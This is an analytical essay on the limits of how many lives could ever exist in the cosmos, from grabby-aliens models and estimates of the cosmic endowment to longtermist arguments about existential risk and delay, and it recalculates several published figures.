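In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start by asking why humanity appeared so early. If life must pass through *n* hard steps to produce a civilisation, and each step usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all in time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would be a million times as likely to succeed. Small stars last for trillions of years, so nearly all civilisations should arise long after ours.

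Their explanation for our early arrival is that "loud" civilisations will soon fill the universe, so a civilisation like ours can only arise before then, while there is still empty space. Loud civilisations expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and last until they meet others.

The model has three inputs. The first is the number of hard steps, which Earth's history suggests is between 3 and 12, with 6 as a middle value. The second is how often loud civilisations appear, which is set by assuming that today is a typical date for one to begin. The third is how fast they expand, which must be more than about half the speed of light, because we would probably see slower ones in our sky.

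On these assumptions, loud civilisations already occupy 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The affectable universe contains about 38 billion galaxies at the density Hanson and colleagues use. If they are right, neighbours would confine our descendants to less than a thousandth of the galaxies that dark energy leaves within reach.

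The estimate depends on humanity having arrived surprisingly early. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity could be as late as the 11th percentile of arrival times even with six hard steps, which hardly needs a special explanation. Some astronomers think that flares and other hazards make small stars poorly suited to life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life must follow a path like Earth's.

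Estimates of the number of hard steps are based on Earth alone. If the steps are spread evenly, the 1.1 billion years that Hanson and colleagues assume complex life has left on Earth imply 3.9 steps, while the 0.4 billion years before life first appeared imply 12.5. If plants can survive for another 1.8 billion years, which recent climate simulations suggest is possible, the first estimate falls to 2.4.

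Humanity has also not begun to expand and may never do so, so today's date is an odd choice for when expansion typically starts. Hanson and colleagues compare using it to estimating a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, even if you don't jump. The comparison works only if civilisations like ours usually become loud soon or not at all.

The speed estimate assumes that occupied galaxies look noticeably different from empty ones. If the differences are subtle, expansion could be slower, and Hanson and colleagues suggest searching the sky for faint circular borders around occupied regions. Because the model sets the speed using the fact that we see no other civilisations, that fact can't also count as evidence for the model.

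If the model assumes six hard steps, even one other civilisation in the Milky Way's past would require more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one. Finding traces of such a civilisation would therefore suggest that very few civilisations at our stage ever spread between galaxies.

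## How many lives the limits allow

Published estimates of how many people could ever live run from about 10¹⁴ to 10⁵⁸. Nearly all of them multiply the same few factors:

lives = places in reach × share used × people in each place at once × duration / length of a life

A place can be a planet, a star or a galaxy. If an estimate starts from a store of energy instead, the duration drops out, because people who use the store more slowly can live on it for longer:

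lives = energy in reach × share used / (power per person × length of a life)

The totals differ mainly because researchers made different assumptions about where people will live and whether they will be biological or digital, and because some counted lives over one century and others over the whole future. Numbers this large are easiest to compare by their exponents, so a factor of a thousand counts as three powers of ten.

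### From one planet to a supercluster

If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a century, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁶ lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this figure, which is about 100,000 times the number of people who have lived so far. With eight billion people at a time, roughly today's population, the total would be 8 × 10¹⁶.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity loses for each century it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, though he concluded that safety matters much more than speed. He assumed the supercluster has 10¹³ stars. With 10 billion people around each, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and a century's delay would lose about that many lives. His larger figure assumes simulated people. If a computer powered by one star performs 10⁴² operations a second and a human mind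 needs 10¹⁷, each star can support 10²⁵ minds, and a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives. An early wiki entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum misstated this figure as 10²⁸, which is ten billion times too small.

In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the astronomer Ćirković got a much higher number for the same supercluster. He started from the light its stars give off in a century, about 10⁴⁸ joules, and assumed that a tenth of it could power computers at the present background temperature of 2.7 K. At the minimum energy per bit, that would process 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits. He divided this by 10²³ bits, Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being, and concluded that each century of delay loses 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives.

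That number counts seconds of human life, because Dyson got 10²³ bits from the entropy a person produces in about one second, at 200 watts and body temperature. A century contains about 3 billion seconds, so the same energy would support about 1.6 × 10³⁷ century-long lives. With this correction, Ćirković's estimate is within a factor of ten of Bostrom's.

### Counting the whole future

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a longer calculation, which the online post *How big is the cosmic endowment* reprints. It covers every star that probes could reach, for as long as people could live there. Probes could reach about 2 × 10²⁰ stars at 99 percent of light speed, or 6 × 10¹⁸ at half of light speed. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives a theoretical limit of 4 × 10²⁰ stars.

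| Step | Biological people | Digital people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in reach | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Share used | 10% | all |
| People at once per star used | 10⁹ | 10²⁹ |
| Lifetimes, one after another | 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Total | 10³⁵ | about 10⁵⁸ |

The biological column assumes that a tenth of stars have a planet people could live on, and that each such planet is home to a billion people for a billion years. Bostrom considers the resulting total far too low because people could also live in rotating habitats, which would raise it to perhaps 10⁴³ lives.

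For the digital column, he assumes that a Dyson swarm collects 10²⁶ watts from each star. With that power, computers running close to the Landauer limit at room temperature can perform 10⁴⁷ operations a second. A typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, or 30 billion years, so all the stars together can power 10⁸⁵ operations. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* gives the same total. One mind running at 10¹⁸ operations a second for a century uses about 10²⁷ operations, so the total is enough for 10⁵⁸ lives.

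Bostrom's two estimates of the number of possible digital lives, 10³⁸ and 10⁵⁸, differ by 20 powers of ten, mostly because the larger one counts more stars over a longer period. The extra stars add seven powers, and counting the whole life of the stars instead of one century adds more than eight. The larger estimate also assumes better computers, which adds five, but it assumes each mind needs more computing power, which subtracts one.

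### Newberry's scenarios

Bostrom asked how many people could exist, while Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how many we should expect under four scenarios. For Earth, Newberry assumes a population of 11 billion for a million years, about how long a mammal species lasts. For the Solar System, Newberry multiplies Earth's population by 2 billion, because the Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much light as Earth receives. For the Milky Way, Newberry multiplies again by the number of stars, at least 10¹¹.

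In this last step, Newberry gives 10²⁵, but 2 × 10¹⁹ people per star times 10¹¹ stars is 2 × 10³⁰. The error carries over to the figure for the affectable universe. The figures in the text and the summary table also differ by a factor of ten in both scenarios.

| Where people live | People at once, recalculated | Average duration (years) | Lives, as printed | Lives, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
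| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 1 million | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 billion | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Milky Way | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2.5 trillion | 10³⁵ or 10³⁶ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Affectable universe (4 billion galaxies settled) | 8 × 10³⁹ | 2.5 trillion | 10⁴⁵ or 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |

Anders Sandberg's blog post *What kinds of grand futures are there?* lists populations of at least 10²⁹ for the Milky Way and 10³⁸ across intergalactic distances. These are much closer to the recalculated populations than to the printed 10²⁵ and 10³⁵.

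The recalculated totals for the two largest scenarios are still unreliable, because they assume that stars shine as brightly as the Sun for trillions of years, and only much dimmer stars last that long. An estimate based on energy avoids this mistake because it counts the same starlight only once.

### A bound from starlight

Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains 10⁷⁰ joules of energy in total, and that less than 0.001 percent of its matter will ever turn into starlight. Calculating how many lives this allows takes four steps, assuming that each person lives 80 years and uses 10 kilowatts, roughly what an average American uses now.

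| Quantity | Joules |
|---|---|
| All energy in the affectable universe | 10⁷⁰ |
| The 31 percent that is not dark energy | 3 × 10⁶⁹ |
| The part that stars will radiate, at most | 3 × 10⁶⁴ |
| One life: 10,000 watts for 80 years | 2.5 × 10¹³ |

Dividing the third line by the fourth gives 1.2 × 10⁵¹ lives. If people used the starlight as fast as the stars emit it today, 4 × 10⁴² people could be alive at once, and the energy would last about 24 billion years.

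That many people would also need housing and equipment. At 100 tonnes per person, this would take 4 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms of material, about the mass of all the planets and other solid matter in the affectable universe. Some designs for rotating habitats need three to ten times as much per person. Building material could therefore become scarce before starlight did, unless people extracted more from gas or stars.

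The bound helps explain the gap between the published counts. Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁵ biological lives is nearly 16 powers of ten below it, although he counts about the same number of stars. Thirteen of those powers come from assuming a billion people around each star, when its light could support 10²². Another comes from using only a tenth of the stars, and one and a half come from stopping after a billion years.

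Newberry's recalculated total of 2 × 10⁵⁰ is below the bound, but only because the bound allows each person much less energy than Newberry's method does. That method gives each person an equal share of the sunlight that strikes Earth, about 20 megawatts. At that rate, all the energy the stars will radiate would support about 5 × 10⁴⁷ lives, roughly 1/400 of Newberry's total.

### What each factor is worth

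The next table starts from 10⁵¹ and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect in powers of ten |
|---|---|
| Wait a billion years before setting out | −0.1 |
| Travel at half of light speed | −0.9 |
| Travel at a tenth of light speed | −3 |
| Lose galaxies to other civilisations, as Hanson and colleagues estimate | −3.1 to −5.6 |
| Never leave the Local Group | −8.6 |
| Give each person 20 megawatts | −3.3 |
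| Feed the stars' mass to black holes, at 5.7% efficiency | +1.8 |
| Turn all the mass of the stars into energy | +3 |
| Turn all matter into energy, dark matter included | +5 |
| Replace people with digital minds that use 20 watts, like a brain | +2.7 |

Whether craft leave the Local Group affects the number of possible lives more than how fast they travel. Expanding beyond the Local Group at a tenth of light speed adds more than five powers of ten to the number, and travelling at nearly light speed adds another three. A billion years of delay has less effect than almost any uncertainty in the other inputs.

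Much larger gains are possible in theory if digital minds run at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because that minimum falls with temperature. The next table assumes that a mind needs 10¹⁸ operations a second and that each operation erases one bit.

| Temperature of the computers | Power per mind (watts) | Powers of ten added to 10⁵¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | 3 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 |
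| 2.7 K, today's background | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.6 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 14 |
| About 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the lowest possible | 3 × 10⁻³⁵ | 38.5 |

The first row gives nearly 10⁵⁸, so Bostrom's digital count is the starlight bound with much less power used per mind. In the last row, a single disputed assumption affects the result more than all the others combined. The estimate requires computers that keep working near that temperature for perhaps 10¹³⁰ years, and Bennett, Hanson and Riedel dispute that waiting for the universe to cool brings any such gain. Biological people gain nothing from a colder universe, because their bodies have to stay at 37 °C.

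### The weakest factors

Every count of digital lives depends on the assumption that a computer which does what a brain does would also have experiences. Bostrom's 2003 argument relies on the view that consciousness comes from how a brain is organised rather than what it is made of. Many philosophers hold that view and others reject it, and no calculation in physics can settle the question. If the view is wrong, the computers might add no lives to the total, however long they ran.

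Newberry argues that digital people could exist one day, citing surveys in which most machine learning experts expected computers to match human workers eventually. But the surveys were about ability, and Newberry concedes that a machine with human-level abilities need not be a person. Newberry therefore considers digital people less likely than such machines.

The limit is near 10⁵⁸ lives or higher if digital consciousness is possible, and near 10⁵¹ if it isn't. Someone who gives digital consciousness a 1 percent chance could multiply 10⁵⁸ by 0.01 and get 10⁵⁶, which is a legitimate average but not a likely number of lives.

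The computing power that a mind needs is also uncertain. Arbital multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second to get 10¹⁶ operations a second, but calls it doubtful that so few operations could reproduce what a synapse does. Bostrom used 10¹⁷ in 2003 and 10¹⁸ in 2014. If a faithful copy had to track the chemistry inside each cell, it could need many thousands of times more computing power. At 7 × 10²¹ operations a second, a perfect computer at room temperature would draw 20 watts, the same as a brain, and the number of digital lives would fall from almost 10⁵⁸ to about 6 × 10⁵³.

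Bostrom's figure could also be too low, because a mind designed from scratch might need far fewer operations than a copy of a brain, and reversible computers could get more operations from each joule. He therefore calls it a lower bound on what is possible, but this is true only if all the other assumptions hold, including the one about consciousness.

A reader's comment under *How big is the cosmic endowment* raises a problem with the unit itself. Digital beings might be copyable, practically immortal, or joined in swarms with no clear individuals, and then nobody could say how many lives a computer was running. Ćirković avoids part of this problem by adding up observer-moments, short stretches of someone's experience:

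total = ∫ N(t) σ(t) dt

Here *N* is the number of observers at time *t* and σ is the number of moments each has per unit of time. One person who lives a million years then counts as much as 10,000 people who live a century each. Using the formula still requires a way to tell one observer from another, which a swarm would lack.

The starlight bound is the same whether or not most matter is usable, because starlight comes only from stars. But Ord puts dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies at 98 percent of all matter, so if they can't be used, the gain over starlight from turning matter into energy falls from a factor of 100,000 to about 2,000.

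### Black holes and horizons

Evaporating black holes add nothing to the count of biological lives because they release their energy too slowly. Black holes now hold about 0.02 percent of all matter. If they evaporate completely, as Hawking calculated, they will release some 6 × 10⁶⁵ joules, about 20 times as much as all the stars will radiate. This would raise the starlight bound by 1.3 powers of ten if total energy were the only limit. But for most of the time they take to evaporate, all the black holes in the affectable universe together would supply less than a billionth of a watt, and one person needs 10,000 watts.

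Smaller black holes are brighter, and one that gave off 10 kilowatts would weigh roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, as much as an asteroid about five kilometres across. It would turn almost all of its mass into radiation, but nobody knows how to make one. Ordinary black holes could matter more for extremely slow digital minds, because evaporating black holes will be among the last sources of energy.

Cosmic horizons limit the number of possible lives in two ways. The edge of the affectable universe makes the amount of reachable matter finite, and faint radiation from the horizon sets the lowest temperature at which a computer can shed heat. Another comment under Bostrom's passage cites a bound of about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ operations, which Krauss and Starkman derived from these two limits. At 10²⁷ operations per life, this allows about 10⁹³ lives. If dark energy fades to nothing, both limits disappear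 and physics may set no maximum.

### Why a bound is not a forecast

To get an upper bound, we give every factor the largest value that physics allows. For the starlight bound, we assume a civilisation leaves now at light speed, surrounds every star it reaches, catches all the light and uses all of it to keep people alive. A real civilisation would fall short on several of these, and the shortfalls multiply. If it travelled at half of light speed, used a tenth of the stars, caught a third of their light and spent a tenth of that on keeping people alive, the total number of lives would be about 2,400 times smaller.

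Physics can't set a value for other factors. People may prefer small populations, as many rich countries now do, or may never want to settle elsewhere. The civilisation also has to survive. Ćirković's formula includes a factor that discounts future years by the chance that humanity dies out before then, but he leaves this factor out of his estimate because nobody knows its value.

Some philosophers argue that a very large total is improbable from the start. Ćirković explains this reasoning, known as the Doomsday Argument, with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. If you draw ball number 7 from one of them, that urn almost certainly holds ten balls. The argument treats people, numbered in order of birth, like the balls. Being born about 60 billionth is more likely if 100 billion people ever live than if 10¹⁸ do. If the two totals seemed equally likely beforehand,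 the smaller would now be 10 million times more likely than the larger.

Newberry replies that the argument is at most a starting point, to be revised using everything else we know about the future. A direct counterargument is that if more people ever live, there are more chances for you to be one of them, which favours the larger future by exactly the same factor and cancels the effect. Philosophers disagree about whether this counterargument is valid, so the Doomsday Argument remains a reason for caution about high totals but doesn't show that they are wrong.

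Newberry tries to forecast the number of future lives by weighting each scenario by its probability, and arrives at about 10³⁰ expected lives. In a sceptical version, Newberry gives settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, rules out settlement beyond it and reserves a trillionth of resources for digital people. Newberry reports 10²⁸ expected lives for this version, but multiplying the listed inputs gives about 10²³.

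Averages like these depend almost entirely on the largest scenario someone is willing to consider. If there is a one in a million chance of 10²⁷ lives in the Solar System, and humanity otherwise stays on Earth and has 10¹⁴ lives, the average is 10²¹. That is ten million times the number of lives in 999,999 cases out of a million.

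## How the limits enter estimates of the long-term future

Counting possible lives gives the size of the largest future that physics allows. To compare choices people could make today, philosophers also need to know how value builds up over time and what could change it. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve. Its height at time *t*, written *v*(*t*), is the value humanity produces at that moment, for example everyone's happiness minus their suffering. The total is the area under the curve from now until humanity ends at time τ:

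V = ∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to τ = average height × τ

If the value of the future is its duration multiplied by its average value per century, making it last a thousand times as long or making it a thousand times better on average multiplies its value by a thousand. This calculation works only if value can be added up across time. Many ethical theories allow this, including some on which extra people alive at the same time count for less and less. An exception is the view that value depends on the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, because the worth of one century then depends on all the others.

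### Four ways to change the curve

Ord considers four simple changes. An advancement makes everything happen δ years earlier, and a speed-up makes everything happen γ times as fast. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount *g* for the rest of time, and an enhancement multiplies its height by *k*.

| Change | Value added if the end date is fixed | Value added if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|
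| Advancement | (final height − present height) × δ | −present height × δ |
| Speed-up | (final height − average height) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | −average height × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain | g × τ | does not apply |
| Enhancement | (k − 1) × average height × τ | does not apply |

Advancing progress by one year means that humanity skips a year at today's level of development. If outside events fix the date of humanity's end, it gains a year at the final level instead, which could be far better. If progress also brings the end forward by a year, nothing replaces the skipped year and the total value of humanity's future falls. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) lists the death of the Sun and asteroid impacts as fixed ends, and nuclear war and resource exhaustion as ends that progress could hasten.

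The cosmic horizon sets a fixed deadline for reaching other galaxies, not for the civilisation's survival. Each year about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies goes out of range, so a civilisation that leaves a year earlier ends up permanently larger by that proportion. Ord calls this kind of gain an enhancement, and in a long future it matters more than the advancement itself. If a settled universe stayed at the same level for a trillion years, one extra year would add a trillionth to the total, while the extra galaxies would add 200 times as much.

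Enhancements are hard to achieve because someone else might have made the same improvement later, in which case acting now adds only the benefits from the years in between. Ord thinks the best candidates are changes to things that will soon become permanent, such as the values that guide a civilisation.

### Safety before speed

An existential risk is one that could permanently destroy humanity's potential, through extinction or a collapse without recovery. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could change the date of settlement by decades at most. Even a small change in the chance of ever settling space therefore matters more than how soon it happens. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

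The rate at which galaxies slip out of reach gives a way to check this. A delay of *d* years pays if it raises the chance of success by a larger share than

d / 5 billion

A delay of one year puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a century one part in 50 million. An improvement of one percent would therefore justify waiting 50 million years, so Bostrom's figure was cautious. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses the same rate to argue against "a grand strategy of haste". Since the number of galaxies in reach grows with the cube of speed, craft faster by one part in 15 billion would also make up for a lost year.

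But waiting also has risks. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković mentions a traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a 1 in 100 million chance each year of wiping out humanity. The estimate is rough, but if it is right and settlements elsewhere would survive such an impact, the expected loss from asteroids during a year spent only on Earth is 50 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. The argument supports delay only if people use the time to reduce risk by more than waiting adds.

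It also assumes that value grows in proportion to resources, so that twice as many galaxies are twice as good. It assumes too that expansion is good on balance and that a benefit counts equally whenever it arrives. If people discounted value by 1 percent a year, a benefit a thousand years away would count for about a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, and distant galaxies would count for almost nothing. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since later generations may be richer and need it less. Ord argues that these reasons don't apply to value itself, and cites evidence that people choosing for others care little about when the benefit comes.

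Bostrom also considered people who think that only those who exist now, or will exist anyway, matter morally. On their view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, and the loss of possible future people isn't a further harm. They would have more reason to want faster progress if it could keep people now alive from dying of old age.

### Can anyone influence a future so distant?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future should largely determine what we do. One objection is that nobody can predict such effects. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, tests this objection with the example of a donor who has a million dollars to give. The donor could fund public health in poor countries, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, or work to prevent extinction, which would slightly raise the chance that civilisation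 survives the next thousand years.

After that, settlers spread from Earth in all directions at a steady speed, so the number of stars they occupy grows with the cube of time. Meanwhile, events that nobody can foresee may cancel whatever difference the donor made. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the donor helped to save. If it had died out instead, another intelligent species could have taken its place. If such events happen at a rate *r*, the chance that none has happened by time *t* is e^(−*rt*). The value of the donation is

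p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, *E* is the yearly value of life on Earth, *S* is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of settled stars.

Tarsney chooses deliberately cautious inputs:

- All human labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
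- Ships travel at a tenth of light speed and start leaving in a thousand years.
- Each star supports 300 million people, with lives about as good as happy lives today.
- Earth supports 6 billion.

| Rate of cancelling events | Value of the safety donation (public health = 1) | Time when the yearly value peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 3,000 years |
| 1 in 7,400 years | 1 | 22,000 years |
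| 1 in 10,000 years | 3.3 | 30,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 33,000 | 300,000 years |
| 1 in a million years | 47 million | 1.3 million years |
| 1 in a billion years | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 3 billion years |

The safety donation is the better choice if cancelling events happen less than once in 7,400 years, a risk of about 1.3 percent per century. At that rate, it produces 99 percent of its value within 75,000 years, when settlers are still in the Milky Way and less than 7,500 light years from Earth. Tarsney leaves cosmic expansion out of the model because the safety donation is already the better choice whenever events a billion years away would make any difference.

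The rate matters so much because of the cubic growth. Adding up t³e^(−*rt*) over all time gives 6/*r*⁴, so making cancelling events ten times rarer multiplies the value by 10,000 while the settlers are still filling the Milky Way. For the same reason, the break-even rate changes only with the fourth root of *p* × *S* × speed³, so the other inputs have little effect on it. Ships ten times slower would lower the break-even rate from once in 7,400 years to about once in 42,000. A million times as many people per star would raise it to about once in 230 years.

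Whether the safety donation is the better choice depends at least as much on what a million dollars can do for safety as on how far ships can travel. If people never leave the Solar System, the value no longer grows, and the donation is better only if cancelling events happen less than once in about 80 million years. But Tarsney also considers a *p* of one in 10 billion and a Solar System that produces a hundred times as much value as Earth does now. Under those assumptions, the donation is better at any rate below once in about 170 years, even if people never leave the Solar System.

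Nobody knows the right inputs, so Tarsney also averages over possible values. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events happen only once in a million years. These chances alone make the safety donation 47 times as valuable as the health donation, on average. This supports longtermism for anyone willing to act on averages, but Tarsney worries that most of the advantage may come from a chain of assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people doubt that such remote chances should guide a decision, but there is no agreed rule for when to ignore them.

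### If risk stays high

High estimates of existential risk seem to make reducing it more urgent. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that they often do the opposite. Suppose each century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) / r

If the risk *r* is 20 percent per century, the expected value of the future is only four times *v*, the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting the present century. The benefit is therefore *fv*, whatever the risk. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value, because later centuries would be just as dangerous.

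Growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but the increase is much smaller when the risk is high. The table shows the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of value at today's level. The cubic row extends Thorstad's method to cubic growth, the fastest long-run growth possible if space is settled at a steady speed.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
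|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60 | 74,000 | 75 million |

Thorstad's conclusion fits Tarsney's model, since a risk of 20 percent per century is far above Tarsney's break-even rate of 1.3 percent. A pessimist who assumes that the danger is temporary, an idea known as the time of perils, can still think that safety has enormous value. If risk stays at 20 percent for five centuries and then drops to 0.01 percent, the same cut is worth about 80 centuries even without growth. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth about three centuries. Thorstad finds little evidence that risk will fall so far so soon.

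Settling space should lower risk, but it protects best against disasters confined to one planet. Tarsney notes that asteroids and supervolcanoes are probably smaller threats than engineered diseases, nuclear war or artificial superintelligence, against which settlements may offer little protection. Great distance should help against disease and war, but it may not help against anything that can travel as information or send its own probes.

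Thorstad also criticises calculations that start from cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time before some distant date. Cutting the cumulative risk over a billion years from certainty to 99 percent would give humanity only a 1 percent chance of surviving, yet it would require an average risk below 1 in 2 million per century. If the risk starts at 20 percent per century, it would have to fall by a factor of more than 400,000 and stay that low on average for a billion years. A programme that prevents one kind of disaster leaves the others in place. Many estimates also assume that people will fill all the space available, although populations could shrink instead.

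*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that these objections reduce the value of safety without making it small. The probability of a very large future would have to fall as fast as its size grows to cancel out that size, and the essay argues that there is no reason to expect this. For example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that risk falls to one in a million per century after this one. Ignoring every other possibility, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent would be worth about 200 centuries, compared with 0.1 centuries if the risk stayed at 20 percent forever.

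This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on a single estimate of future risk. Unlike Tarsney's most extreme cases, it requires only a 1 percent chance of lasting safety. But that 1 percent is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. We cannot determine from astronomy or physics how stable a civilisation will be in a million years.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, saw no obvious flaw in Bostrom's argument and gave it some weight. But he wouldn't let it dominate his decisions, because he thought it relied on specific, largely speculative predictions about the distant future. He added that someone who saw overwhelming value in the future might not act very differently from someone who saw merely a lot, partly because doing good now can also have large effects later.

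Better physics answers part of Karnofsky's doubt. The size of the affectable universe is known to about 1 percent if the standard cosmological model holds, and the supply of starlight is known well enough to show that a settled future could be enormous. His doubt applies more strongly to self-copying machines, to conscious computers, and to the claim that a particular action today will still matter in that future.

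### If more is not proportionally better

The value of distant galaxies also depends on how each settled system contributes. If every system produces value for as long as people live there, the total value produced per year grows with the cube of time. Ord notes that if each system instead supplies a fixed stock of energy or material, quadratic growth may be a better model, because the amount of new stock reached each year depends on the surface area of the expanding region.

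Value could also grow much more slowly than resources, for example with the logarithm of the number of settled stars, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Reaching only the Local Group instead of the whole affectable universe would then lose about 40 percent of the value per year, compared with nearly all of it if value were proportional to the number of stars. A year's delay would reduce value by about one part in 240 billion. Value would still be proportional to how long it lasts, so on this view stars burning out or a cosmic collapse would matter much more than how far ships can travel.

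### Would expansion bring war?

If life in space contained more suffering than happiness, the curve would lie below zero and a larger future would be worse. The philosopher Torres argued in 2018 that this is the likely result of expansion. Torres expected settlers to evolve into many species with different minds, religions and political systems. No central authority could keep the peace over such distances, so each group would live in fear of the others and often fight them. Torres also warned that somebody might run computer simulations in which billions of conscious beings suffer.

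Ćirković replies that aggression is a product of natural selection, and that descendants who design themselves or live as software would lose it. This is his weakest point, because he concedes that differing goals and ideologies could still cause conflict and simply places the burden of proof on Torres.

His argument about distance is better. Attackers would have to send forces across light years, while defenders could use all the resources of a star system and destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Anyone who needed materials could instead get them from billions of undefended stars. He also dismisses the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as the galaxy gives off as light in nearly 500,000 years.

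Although distance makes conquest difficult, it does much less to prevent destruction, because an attacker could kill people without pulling stars apart. A one-tonne craft at 90 percent of light speed has as much kinetic energy as 28 billion tonnes of TNT, and a civilisation able to send craft to other galaxies could launch many of them. Defenders would have little warning, because each craft would arrive soon after the light from its launch.

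Ćirković is right that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement alike. Ćirković compares message delays between nearby stars to those that ancient empires had to manage, and thinks the problems Torres describes could arise only across distances the size of a galaxy or larger. He adds that people on Earth could also divide into very different kinds of beings. If diversity leads to war, Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing it on Earth too, which Ćirković finds repugnant.

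Staying at home might not avoid the danger either. If other civilisations exist, they could take the resources humanity leaves unused, and on Torres's assumptions they might attack Earth. This objection holds only if such civilisations are close enough to reach us, and nobody knows whether they are. Neither side has shown whether lives in a settled galaxy would be good on balance. Someone who thinks they would be bad has reason to welcome the cosmic horizon, because it limits the harm.

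### Who owns the stars, and what for

In many possible futures, humanity survives but does little with what it has, so the outcome is neither a disaster nor the best possible. William MacAskill, Fin Moorhouse and others at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, examined these outcomes in work published in 2025 and 2026. They question Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. They think the rule makes sense only if nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless.

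Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving, but if it survives, its future would on average achieve only 20 percent of its possible value. The expected value is then 18 percent of the maximum. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 20 percent, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 90 percent. This comparison shows how much each improvement could add, but not which is easier to make.

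The Forethought researchers give an example in which reducing the risk of extinction conflicts with improving the value of a surviving civilisation. An authoritarian world government could cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but it would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 percent. Accepting it would reduce the expected value of the future from 99 to 95 percent of what a free and lasting civilisation could achieve.

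Some writers expect different groups to control different star systems. If defending a system is much easier than taking it, as Ćirković also argues, wars of conquest would be unlikely and whoever settled a system first could keep it indefinitely. The value of the future would then depend on how those first claims were divided and what each owner did with its share. Rules about who may claim resources in space could therefore be among the few present decisions whose effects last for billions of years.

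Permanent claims also weaken the case for patience. Humanity as a whole would lose almost nothing by waiting a century, but a country or company that waited that long could lose every nearby star to a rival. Each group would have a reason to hurry even if all would benefit from waiting. Agreeing on claims before anyone can reach another star could remove that pressure, provided that later generations kept to the agreement.

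Critics reply that Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb. Rival governments can also agree more easily on avoiding extinction than on what a good future would look like. And if resources are divided among very many groups, good and bad uses may average out, leaving little for anyone today to influence. The case for early rules is strongest if only a few groups make the first claims and nobody can later undo them.

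### Which limits change the conclusions

The radius of the affectable universe changes the size of the future but hardly affects most of these comparisons. If value is proportional to resources, halving the number of reachable galaxies halves both the benefit of survival and the loss from delay. Similarly, if the stars die later, both survival and a better civilisation are worth more.

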